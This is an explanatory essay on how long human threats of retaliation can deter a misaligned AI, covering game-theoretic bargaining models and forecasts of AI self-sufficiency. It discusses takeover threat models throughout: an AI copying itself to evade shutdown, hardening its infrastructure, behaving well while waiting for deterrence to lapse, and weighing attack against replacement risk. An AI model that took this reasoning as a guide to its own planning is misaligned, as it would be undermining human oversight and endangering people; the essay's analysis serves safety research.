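# How long human threats of retaliation can deter AI systems

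## What human retaliation against AI means and when it deters

Deterrence is the use of threats to keep another party from doing something it might otherwise do. The idea began in criminology, where the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham supposed that criminals weigh the punishment they risk against the gain they expect. Strategists built it into a theory during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities. Lawrence Freedman of King's College London gives the usual definition in his introduction to a 2021 volume edited by Osinga and Sweijs: A deters B by convincing B that the likely losses from a step are greater than the gains B expects.

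Whether people could deter an AI in this way is a newer question. It concerns an AI system, or several acting together, that can plan and is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might gain by seizing money, computers or territory, or by getting rid of people altogether. Today it would also have a lot to lose, because people mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and staff the data centres that keep AI going (together, the AI production stack). People can stop doing that work or wreck the equipment. Both threats weaken if robots take over the work and AI-designed defences protect the equipment.

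Much of the writing on AI and deterrence concerns states threatening other states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states respond to a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. That threat is meant to influence a government, which has citizens and cities to worry about. A threat against the AI itself might involve the same missile and the same data centre, but it has to change what the AI plans to do.

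### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment threatens losses after an attack, so that the attacker ends up worse off even if the attack succeeds. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. If an AI is considering releasing a pathogen, a threat to bomb its data centres afterwards is punishment, while stockpiled vaccines and locks that keep the AI out of laboratories are denial. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the MAIM proposal, notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But denial may not deter at all unless it comes close to guaranteeing failure.

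Some human actions could serve as either denial or punishment. Cutting the power to a data centre is denial if people do it while an attack is running from there, and punishment if they do it a week later to harm the AI in return. Strictly speaking, only punishment is retaliation, but both can use the same means, such as circuit breakers or missiles, so an AI that protects itself against one has usually partly protected itself against the other.

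Deterrence preserves the existing state of affairs. Once an AI has taken over a chip plant, a threat meant to make it give the plant back is compellence, which *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) distinguishes from deterrence as an attempt to change behaviour that has already begun. By then, the aggressor may be deterring its victim from trying to recover what it lost, as Freedman points out about human adversaries.

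### What people could do to an AI

The least violent way for humans to retaliate is to withhold their labour. Grid operators, miners, data-centre technicians and chip engineers could refuse to work. Nobody has counted how many people AI depends on, but in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the technology journalist Lee, Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions. A strike would require a great many people to hold out together, perhaps while the AI bribes or threatens them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes a broader version, in which people threaten to produce only enough for their own subsistence, leaving little for an AI to steal.

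People could also cut power and networks. Thompson's list of sanctions includes milder, regulatory measures, such as fines, caps on electricity and computing, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of any bond the AI has posted for good behaviour. More severely, people could black out data centres or take down the internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) concluded that a global internet shutdown would not be fully effective because the network has too many redundant routes. It would also badly disrupt essential services, and would at best contain the AI without removing it.

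Physical destruction is the next step up. In a 2023 article in *TIME*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Destroying chip plants would take longer to affect an AI because the AI would lose future computers rather than existing ones, but that loss may matter more to a system that plans to grow.

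As a last resort, people could use nuclear weapons, either aiming warheads at AI facilities or detonating them in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids below. Vermeer judged a pulse attack highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances. Its effect on real equipment is very uncertain, covering the whole world would probably take hundreds of detonations, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

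Vermeer asked whether such measures would defeat an AI that had already spread around the world, and he deliberately left deterrence out. Deterrence requires less, since the damage only has to outweigh what the AI would gain by attacking. A strike that spared a third of an AI's computers would fail to eradicate it, but threatening that strike might still be an excellent deterrent.

### Four parts of a credible threat

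A credible threat is one whose target believes that the threatener can carry it out and would do so. MIRI offers a checklist of seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line, the forbidden act that triggers the response: people have to be able to define it, watch it and announce it. The other four are capability, will, potency (whether the loss is big enough) and responsiveness (whether the target weighs costs at all). Adapted slightly to an AI, they give the following test:

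1. People can act, even after the AI has moved first.
2. They would act, despite the harm to themselves.
3. Enough of the action gets through.
4. The AI minds the loss.

An AI "minds" a loss if the loss would set back its goals and it takes this into account when it plans, whether or not it has feelings. A threat has to meet all four conditions to deter the AI, and strength on three of them does not make up for failing the other.

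The first condition for deterrence is that humans can still retaliate after the AI has acted. For example, a cluster of data centres might depend on a single power line. The local authorities would accept a blackout, which would stop every machine, and the AI badly wants the machines to keep running. But if the AI starts by locking the operators out of the switching system, nobody can open the breaker. Nuclear planners faced this problem in the 1950s, when analysts at the RAND Corporation showed that a well-designed first strike might leave the victim unable to retaliate. The superpowers eventually responded with missile submarines, which an attacker could not easily find. The equivalent against an AI would be something like a hand-operated switch, with a crew who know when to use it without being told over a network.

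A threat can fail to deter an AI solely because humans would be unwilling to carry it out. A government may have the warheads for an electromagnetic pulse that would certainly cripple an AI, and the AI may care very much about staying in operation. But if the pulse would also shut down the country's hospitals and water supply, the AI can reasonably expect that no one will order it. In Thompson's model, people leave a theft unpunished whenever punishing it would hurt them more than the theft did, so an AI that foresees this steals. American guarantees to Europe had the same flaw during the Cold War, because honoring them would have required an American president to risk American cities to protect European ones.

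A threat can also fail because the attack would reach too few of its targets. Suppose the air force is ready, the public supports a strike and the AI strongly wants to keep its hardware, but the missiles reach only four of sixty data centres and the work moves to the rest. Sabotage often has the same problem. MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked centrifuges, and estimates that it probably reached 11% of the machines it could have affected.

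The AI may also not care about retaliation. Suppose its only aim is to change the result of an election on Tuesday, and people can and certainly would destroy every chip it runs on by Friday, leaving nothing of it. The threat gives the AI no reason to hold back, because it will already have what it wanted.

Whether a threat deters an AI depends on the AI's estimate of it, which people cannot see. An AI might attack because it doubts a threat that people would carry out, or hold back because it believes one that they no longer would or could. The absence of an attack is therefore poor evidence that the threat is real, or even that it deterred the AI. Freedman points out that when a state does not act after being threatened, the threat may have worked, or the state may never have meant to act.

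### Why an AI is an unusual target

Cold War threats targeted things that any government values, above all its people and cities, which an AI does not have. Lonergan stresses that whoever makes a threat has to know what the adversary values. People may not know what a misaligned AI values, since its goals are by definition not the ones they meant to give it. The safest guess is that almost any goal requires computers, electricity and time. Lonergan, who is writing about rival states, similarly suggests threatening energy supplies, data centres and access to advanced chips.

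An AI can also exist in many copies. Vox reported in January 2026 that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, and that a rogue system trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to any servers it could reach. This makes it very hard to threaten an AI with death, particularly if it can restore itself from a backup. But the copies still need chips to run on, so a threat against a large share of the world's chips keeps much of its force even when a threat against one particular system no longer deters.

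Unlike Moscow and Washington, people and AI draw power from the same grid. They also use the same cables, ports and factories, so much of what people might destroy in retaliation is their own. Vermeer says people should use an electromagnetic pulse only if it would hurt the AI's ability to threaten them more than it hurts their ability to respond. An AI with shielded robots or good backups could end up stronger relative to people.

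Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Lonergan argues that a deterrent threat also needs reassurance, an implied promise that the target won't be punished if it holds back. But people who discovered a misaligned AI would probably want to retrain or delete it however well it had behaved. An AI that expects this has less to lose by attacking.

An AI today depends on human workers for its electricity, whereas no Cold War power depended on its enemy's workers in this way. If an AI killed the people who run the grid, it would lose the grid even if no one decided to retaliate. This protects people better against killing than against conquest, because an AI that took control and forced the workers at gunpoint to keep running the grid would still have electricity.

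### The forecasting question and three dates

The question is how likely people are, in any given future year, to still hold at least one threat or combination of threats that passes all four parts of the test against an AI that can plan and would otherwise attack. The answer is a probability for each year, not a single deadline. It is separate from the chance that an AI will want to attack and from the question of who would win.

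Discussions of AI risk often conflate three dates that affect how long threats of retaliation can deter AI. The defeat date is when AI could overpower people, whether by killing, confining or ruling them. The independence date is when AI no longer needs people. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines this milestone as the existence of an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. The impunity date is when people can no longer seriously harm AI, however much they are prepared to suffer. After that date, any threat of serious retaliation is a bluff, but threats may stop being credible earlier if the only weapons people have left are ones they would not dare to use.

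An AI could become able to defeat humanity well before it could survive without people. According to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND team studied how an AI might exterminate humanity and concluded that it would need four things: the objective itself, control of the physical systems that do the killing, the ability to get human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human support. The team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality. An AI that released them while people still maintained the power stations would defeat humanity, but it would then shut down as the equipment failed.

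AI systems could stop depending on people before they are safe from human retaliation. If robots replaced every worker in a chip plant, a labor strike could no longer shut it down, but a missile still could. A fully self-sufficient AI would therefore still have strong reason to fear an attack if all its chips came from a few enormous factories.

The reverse order is also possible, and here the number of people AI needs matters. Cotra argues that once it has fallen to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to keep an AI going. The threat of a general strike would then be empty years before the last human job disappeared, and if the AI had also protected its facilities against attack, people would have nothing left to threaten it with. Lee doubts that the number can fall so far while robots still fall short of people, because the remaining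 jobs would be scattered around the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, he says, somebody has to be at that mine. If Lee is right, withdrawing labour remains a serious threat until AI is quite close to full independence.

An AI might even become safe from human retaliation before it is able to defeat humans. If it had modest needs and ran on computers that no one could locate, people could take very little from it, even if it had no means of conquering anybody.

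Of the three, the impunity date is also the one people can most directly change, because it depends on their own preparations as well as the AI's. Each human capacity to retaliate expires separately. The threat to withdraw labour weakens as general-purpose robots (machines that can do many different physical tasks without being rebuilt for each) learn the remaining jobs. Power cuts no longer deter the AI once it controls its own generators, and air strikes no longer deter it once it can intercept the missiles or rebuild faster than people can bomb. The impunity date comes only when the last of these capacities is gone, and people could postpone it by building a new one before then.

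## Models of deterrence and what would make it fail

A threat can stop deterring an AI even while people can still carry it out, because deterrence depends on what each side expects to gain and lose. Formal models make those comparisons explicit. Their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions, and several models assume that people still produce things an AI wants.

### A game of theft and punishment

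*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models deterrence as a two-move game. A superintelligent AI wants to make as many paperclips as it can and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own. The AI first chooses whether to buy the zinc at the market price or steal it. If it steals, people either do nothing or impose sanctions, which means taking the zinc back and punishing the AI.

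| What happens | The AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | E | Their best result |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | S | −H (the harm of the theft) |
| The AI steals and people sanction it | −P (the punishment) | −C (the cost of sanctioning) |

The AI gains more from stealing than from trading (S is more than E) because it doesn't have to pay for the zinc. We can solve the game by working backward from how people respond to a theft. They compare what they would lose by sanctioning the AI (C) with what they lost from the theft (H). If C is larger, they don't sanction it, and an AI that foresees this will steal. If C is smaller, the AI can expect punishment, so it compares −P with E and trades.

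Deterrence therefore needs two conditions. People must lose less by punishing a theft than they lose from the theft itself, and the AI must gain less from a punished theft than from trade. Thompson examines what happens when the first condition fails but assumes the second. An AI that protects its equipment makes the second condition harder to meet, because it reduces P.

The first condition looks easy to meet when the harm is enormous, as long as someone survives to retaliate. It is harder to meet when the harm is small. Thompson accepts that people would tolerate some minor thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. But suppose each theft costs people 9 and imposing sanctions costs them 10. People who judged each theft separately would never respond, even if the AI stole a hundred times, costing them 900 in total. They would do better to punish the first theft at a loss, if that convinced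 the AI that they would punish the rest.

The game also has no uncertainty. People either will punish or won't, and the punishment always works. A real AI would have to guess whether people would punish it and whether the punishment would work.

### If people cannot punish the AI

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to sanction, and looks for other reasons it might hold back.

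One is competition. Several equally strong AIs each control an area, and people can move their zinc production from one area to another. The local AI can steal everything at once, which is worth S, but people then flee and it collects only a smaller amount, s, in each later period. Or it can skim a moderate amount, T, in every period, and people stay. Skimming is the better choice if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

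where δ is the AI's discount factor, meaning how much it values something next period compared with the same thing now. A very patient AI has a δ close to 1. The right-hand side is the extra it gets by grabbing everything today, and the left-hand side is what the grab costs it later.

Even if people have nowhere to flee, the same inequality can protect them. People who have lost everything have little reason to go on producing, so an AI with a lasting hold over them may gain more by taxing them than by taking everything. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, and expects an AI to be patient because it can restore itself from backups and has no natural lifespan. But the same logic covers slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, medical care and education as long as these raised people's output.

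In the hardest case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People respond by producing only for their own subsistence, so an AI that wants zinc has to pay for it in advance. It will pay if its discount factor is at least I/E, where I is what it gets by ignoring people and E is what it gets from trade.

All three arguments depend on people producing something that the AI cannot get as easily without them. Robots could therefore weaken the argument from taxation. Suppose that stealing everything is worth 100 and taxing is worth 40 a period. If the stolen mines yield only 10 a period afterwards, because the miners have given up, any AI with a discount factor above about 0.67 prefers to tax. If robots can get 30 a period out of the same mines, that threshold rises to about 0.86, and at 38 it rises to about 0.97. At 40, no AI prefers to tax, however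 patient it is, because the seized mines yield as much as the tax would and the AI also keeps the initial 100.

Competition fails similarly, because miners who leave for a rival's territory no longer take the output with them, and the rival has no particular reason to want them. Payment in advance fails once the AI can supply itself, since it then gains as much by ignoring people as by trading with them. A subsistence strike also leaves the mines and power stations standing, and these are worth stealing once robots can run them.

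Thompson replies that even an AI that is better than people at everything would gain by leaving the dull work to them, since its processing power might be better used for designing nanomachines than for mining zinc. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it is sound as long as the AI's time is scarce. But if the AI can build another robot and run another copy of itself, the alternative to employing a miner is a slightly larger robot fleet, which may cost less than the land and energy the miner uses. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would be worthwhile, but the miner's land may be worth more to the AI than that trade.

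Thompson suggests that if an AI needs nothing from people, they could still bribe it to limit the damage it does to them, and that they would be willing to offer more to prevent greater damage. But a bribe works only if people have something the AI wants. Automation weakens the original version of the model with sanctions less than the other three versions, because a threat to destroy an AI's chips does not depend on anyone needing human workers.

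### Why the two sides might fail to reach a deal

The terms of trade are fixed in Thompson's game, but real adversaries can bargain. In the political science paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) models when bargaining fails. War harms both sides, so whatever the outcome, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand without fighting. Fearon therefore tries to explain why they sometimes fail to agree.

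Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this bargaining model to AIs with roughly human-level power. The two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins the pot with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of it. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from a war, so both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 of the pot. The width of that range is always d, the fraction of the pot that war would destroy.

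People's ability to retaliate raises d. If the AI protects itself, d falls, and its chance of winning probably rises. If p rises to 0.8 and d falls to 0.1, the AI will insist on at least 0.72, and people will concede up to 0.82. A deal is still possible, but it is much worse for people. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that in this simple model, if both sides know the odds, the threatened side always prefers to give way, no matter how much it must concede. So the first sign that people are losing their power to retaliate might be a series of demands that they find it wise to accept.

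Fighting requires something more, such as a disagreement about who would win. Suppose that d is 0.2, the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7, and people put it at 0.4. The AI won't accept a share smaller than 0.56 and people won't give up more than 0.52, so no deal is acceptable to both. Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement to be common. People have trouble measuring what AI systems can do, there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and many people may assume that an AI could never be a serious opponent.

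Talking might not settle the matter because, as Fearon argues, each side has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it to get a better deal. To be convincing, people who threaten an AI also need to show that they can hurt it, but the AI may learn from the demonstration what to fix. For example, a crew can't prove that its hidden manual switch works without making the switch less useful.

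Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities and more research into how AI systems reason, so that the two sides would be more likely to agree about the odds. This would help if ignorance were the only obstacle. But Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler, because it became surer that he wanted more than it was prepared to concede. Better tools for reading an AI's goals might likewise make people more willing to fight it.

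Retaliation is also hard to keep limited. A modest punishment is easier to threaten credibly than an all-out attack, but only if people think it will stay modest. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

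Human enemies have conventions that help them expect restraint from each other, such as sparing civilians or stopping at a border. An AI has no civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein mentions one remedy from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that adversaries publish price lists for acts of war. A list for AI might match each human city to a particular cluster of computers.

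### When power is shifting

Even if both sides know the odds, a deal can fail because one of them would later have reason to break it. Powell describes a side that is strong now but expects to weaken. Its opponent can promise to treat it well in future, but if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the opponent will want to break that promise. The weakening side expects this, so it uses its power while it still has it.

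Humanity may be in that position with AI. Suppose the two sides bargain over a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds, and the winner of a war in the first round keeps the pot in both. War destroys a fifth of each pot. The AI has a 0.1 chance of winning a war in the first round and a 0.8 chance in the second. If people fight in the first round, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 in each round, or 1.44 in all. If they wait, the AI can insist on 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, of the second pot, leaving them 0.36. Even if the AI gives them the whole first pot to keep the peace, they get only 1.36, so they do better to fight. If the AI's chance rose only to 0.5, peace could bring them as much as 1.6.

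Fearon argues that growing power alone does not explain a preventive war. The rising side has good reason to offer concessions, because it doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak. But it can't guarantee that it will honor them once it is strong, and an AI that will soon be faster, more numerous and better protected has the same problem. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how both sides could have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate, since people fear that the AI will become more powerful than them and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. They also suggest that governments may be slow to start preventive wars over superintelligence because policymakers regard it as science fiction. The same disbelief could make people slow to threaten an AI.

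Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch. An AI that agrees to one becomes weaker, so it will be in a worse position the next time the two sides bargain. The reverse applies to anything people might offer the AI in exchange for peace. If they let it own power stations or robot factories, they give up part of the threat that was supposed to make it keep its word.

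How serious these problems are depends on whether power will shift so quickly. Monteiro and Debs note in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that large, rapid economic shifts between states have been very rare, so there are few historical cases to show what happens in one. Goldstein cites research suggesting that bargaining works better when shifts are gradual than when they are sudden. If robots spread slowly through the economy, people and AI could adjust their terms along the way, but a sudden jump in AI capabilities would leave no time for that.

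Trade between people and AIs might keep the peace in the meantime, and Goldstein recommends more of it. But according to earlier work on states cited by Monteiro and Debs, trade supports peace only when neither side fears that the other will cut it off. Threatening to withdraw human labour creates that fear, so it may deter an attack now while giving the AI a strong reason to become independent of human labour.

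Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money indefinitely, so a state may prefer to pay for one war that might end the threat. People who had to keep crews at manual switches and aircraft on alert indefinitely would have this incentive, as would an AI that had to keep spending resources on protecting itself from people.

Goldstein points out that the bargaining model does not apply when one side is vastly more powerful, because that side then loses almost nothing by fighting. People don't negotiate with ants before they step on an anthill. If the stronger side is the AI, p approaches 1 and d approaches 0 in the formula, so the only deal left gives the AI everything.

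An AI that is sure to win a war against people could still be harmed in it, though. A small country with nuclear weapons can deter a superpower even though it would lose the war. Once people can no longer harm an AI in return for an attack, the only models that still apply are Thompson's versions without sanctions, and those require people to be useful to the AI. In all of these models, an AI that people can neither hurt nor help has no reason to leave them alone.

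### How an AI would weigh an attack

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks at the decision from the AI's side. For an AI to seek power in a dangerous way, it has to be able to make plans and act on them, it has to care about outcomes far enough ahead to use the power it gains, and seeking power has to be its best option overall. Whether it is the best option depends on five things:

- how satisfied the AI is with its best alternative to seeking power
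- how much it wants the power it would get if it succeeded (its ambition)
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way (its inhibition)
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails (its failure aversion)

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of succeeding. If she succeeds, she will have to leave the country and live under a false name. She may also like her job, dislike lying and fear prison, and any one of these could stop her.

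Threats can affect this decision by reducing the AI's chance of success or by making failure worse. But Carlsmith points out that if the AI becomes so powerful that it is almost certain to succeed, its aversion to failure hardly matters. It would also have so many routes to power that it could probably find one it had no inhibitions about. Its choice would then depend only on whether it prefers having the power to not having it, and a threat to punish failed attempts would be almost useless. To deter it, people would need a threat that still hurt the AI after a successful attack, as the prospect of life on the run does for the employee.

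Carlsmith and Thompson disagree about whether a short time horizon makes an AI safer. Carlsmith argues that an AI that cares only about the next ten minutes has little reason to seek power, because it wouldn't have time to use it. Thompson warns that building short-sighted AIs could backfire, because a short-sighted AI, like a short-sighted thief, would take everything at once. Both can be right, depending on how long it takes to seize power. A short-sighted AI has little reason to follow a plan that takes years to pay off, but if it can get what it wants this afternoon, it won't care what people might do next week.

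### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are invented and only illustrate how the parts of the decision combine. An AI can keep trading with people, which is worth 60 to it, or seize what it wants, which is worth 100 before any retaliation. It estimates a 0.5 chance that people will be able and willing to retaliate. If they are, there is a 0.8 chance that the retaliation succeeds and the AI loses 200. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 200, or 80. Seizing is therefore worth 20, so the AI prefers to trade.

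Now suppose the AI hardens its infrastructure, with better defences and spare equipment, so that retaliation has only a 0.2 chance of getting through and causes a loss of 100 when it does. The expected loss drops to 10. Seizing is then worth 90, so the threat no longer deters the AI.

| Situation | Chance of retaliation | Chance it gets through | Loss to the AI | Value of seizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
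| Before hardening | 0.5 | 0.8 | 200 | 20 |
| Only the loss is smaller | 0.5 | 0.8 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the chance of getting through is smaller | 0.5 | 0.2 | 200 | 80 |
| After hardening | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 90 |
| After hardening, with certain retaliation | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 80 |

The threat works only if the expected loss is more than 40, the difference between seizing and trading. In the last row, the threat fails even though people have become completely determined to retaliate. To deter the AI, they would have to restore their ability to do damage or raise the value of peace to the AI, Carlsmith's first factor, above 80, which might be easier. The calculation treats the AI as risk-neutral. An AI that strongly feared large losses would be easier to deter than the table suggests.

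### Waiting for the threat to weaken

An AI that expects to finish hardening in five years has a third option, which is to trade now and seize later. If it discounts the future by only 1% a year, a seizure worth 90 in five years is worth about 86 today. That is more than the 20 it would get by attacking now or the 60 it would get by trading for ever, so it waits. The AIs in the fictional scenario *AI 2027* behave similarly, cooperating with people until robots can take over from them.

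But people may replace an AI with a newer system before it can benefit from waiting. If the risk of replacement is 10% a year, the AI has about a 59% chance of lasting five years. Waiting is then worth about 50, compared with 20 for attacking now, so it still waits. If the risk is 40% a year, its chance of lasting five years is under 8% and waiting is worth about 7, so attacking now is better, even though people can still retaliate. With these figures, the AI switches from waiting to attacking at a replacement risk of roughly 25% a year.

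This AI would attack for 20 rather than trade for 60 because it would receive the full 60 only if it were never replaced. If the gains from trade arrive evenly over time, a 10% yearly risk of replacement cuts the value of trading forever to about 5, and a 40% risk cuts it to about 1.5. In this illustration, an AI that seizes power also escapes replacement.

Deterrence may only postpone an attack. An AI waiting to attack would behave well for five years, and people would have trouble telling it apart from one that meant them no harm. Much of what it did to prepare for retaliation, such as buying spare generators, could pass for ordinary business.

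People also largely control the risk of replacement. Frequent replacement makes a hostile AI less likely to survive until the threats against it have failed, but it also gives the AI a reason to act while it can. AI developers already replace their leading models within a year or so, which would put most current systems well into the range where waiting is a poor bet. This may not hold if an AI expects its successor to share its goals, because it would then lose little by being replaced and could leave the attack to the successor.

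People might even prefer that a hostile AI attack early, while they can still retaliate, though this would be little comfort if the attack were a pandemic.

### The last working threat

An AI waiting for a chance to act against humans has to wait until every threat that would be enough to deter it has ended. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the threat of a strike by human workers ends in year 5, the threat of power cuts in year 8, and the threat of air strikes in year 15. If each threat is sufficient by itself, deterrence lasts until year 15. A forecast that deterrence would end when robots replaced the workers would be ten years too early, even if that date was correct for the robots.

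Nobody knows such dates in advance, so for any given year we have to estimate the chance that at least one threat still works. Suppose one threat has a 0.5 chance of still working and another has a 0.6 chance. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the chance that at least one works is 0.8. If instead the first always fails when the second does, the chance that at least one works is only 0.6, because the first threat adds nothing.

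Whether threats fail together depends on what they rely on. If people need the same communications network to order a blackout and an air strike, an AI that takes over the network defeats both. A strike by miners and a bombing raid have less in common, but both could still fail if the AI corrupted the government that was supposed to call for them.

Several threats don't back each other up if all of them are needed to deter the AI. In the earlier illustration, the AI was deterred only if it expected to lose more than 40. Two threats that each carried an expected loss of 25 would deter it together but not separately, so deterrence would end when the first of them failed. If the threats again have chances of 0.5 and 0.6 of still working, the chance that both work is 0.3 if they fail independently and 0.5 if they fail together.

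## Expert forecasts of when AI could run without human labour

The threat of withdrawing human labour could deter AI only until AI can run without it. Very few people have published numerical forecasts of when that could happen, and their forecasts differ by decades.

### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Her ten-year forecast means that if a plague killed every human in the first quarter of 2036, AI systems could probably survive and grow for centuries. They would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz pure enough for silicon wafers, turn the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house them. Later they would also need to find substitutes for anything that ran short.

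Cotra's forecast covers what AI systems are actually running as well as what they are able to do. Suppose an AI could operate a power station through robots, but nobody has installed the robots and people still do the work. If everyone then died, the power might fail before the AI could build the robots, so the AI might not count as self-sufficient. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few people are.

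Lee debated the question with Cotra in June 2026 and put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, or about 2076, and he thought there was a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

If the chance were the same every year, a forecast of 50% over ten years would mean nearly 7% a year, and a forecast of 10% over twenty years would mean about 0.5% a year, a more than tenfold difference. Neither forecaster thinks the chance is constant.

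### Why they disagree

Experts disagree partly about whether robots are limited more by their AI or their hardware. Cotra points out that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and thinks they aren't very useful mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful quite suddenly.

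Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but he expects robot bodies to fall short. He worries about energy use, repairs and the difficulty of building a good hand. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and break down after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee said that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is growing, but that improvements in reliability are harder to predict. If the motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, no learning curve shows when engineers will fix it. Ten years ago, the software in Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of cases correctly. Getting to 99.99% meant cutting errors a hundredfold, and it was very hard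 to predict how long that would take.

They also disagree about how quickly a working technology spreads. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where the company Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all of a person's abilities to the 100 million or 1 billion cheap, repairable robots needed to replace people.

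Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the AI was capable enough. She argues that the industry isn't heavily regulated and that its companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier was slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of the work. And if the necessary capabilities take several more years to arrive, earlier systems will already have automated much of the production stack, so the next generation would be quicker to install.

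Starship is weak evidence against this, because delivering lunches isn't very profitable, whereas AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Waymo is a better example for Lee, because its delay was due to poor reliability rather than a shortage of money. Cotra's argument is also weaker for the thousands of small firms that supply the chip industry indirectly. An AI company has an obvious reason to automate a chip plant, but may have little reason to automate a firm that makes one kind of valve.

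Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle cases like that. She compares physical work with mental work, where programmers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess, and then a single kind of AI learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time. Lee thinks combining a specialised machine with a person will usually be cheaper. The machine might do 95 to 99% of the job, and the person would carry parts to it and repair it. In that case the number of robots could grow for years while most workplaces still needed a person.

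Finally, an AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent system directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to justify giving this a very low probability. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but says it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. This matters for deterrence because people who were counting robots would get no warning, and they would have trouble bombing machines that small.

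### Cotra's six milestones

In spring 2026, Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divided automation into stages, each defined by what would happen if people or machines disappeared from a sector. A sector reaches adequacy when its machines could produce anything at all without people. Losing tractors and other machinery would cut farm yields by well over 90%, but farming still falls short of adequacy because the machines need drivers. If nobody could do farm work, output would fall by 100%.

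AI reaches parity when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, though people may still be better at many important tasks. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. This has already happened in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a computer.

Cotra applies these stages to AI research and AI production (the whole production stack), which gives six milestones. The medians for parity come from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, in which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares her forecasts with his own.

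| Stage | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, and possibly already | No later than production parity |
| Parity | Early 2030 (median) | Mid 2032 (median) |
| Supremacy | Within about a year of research parity | After production parity |

Cotra puts research first because she expects it to speed up everything else. At research parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI, compared with thousands today. The systems they produced could probably learn new skills, including how to control robots, run mines and make chips, from far less data. She thinks automating production would then mainly require installing the AI in enough places and building enough robots.

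Greenblatt's medians are later, at early 2031 for research and late 2034 for production. His production milestone is also harder to reach, because it includes everything needed to win wars.

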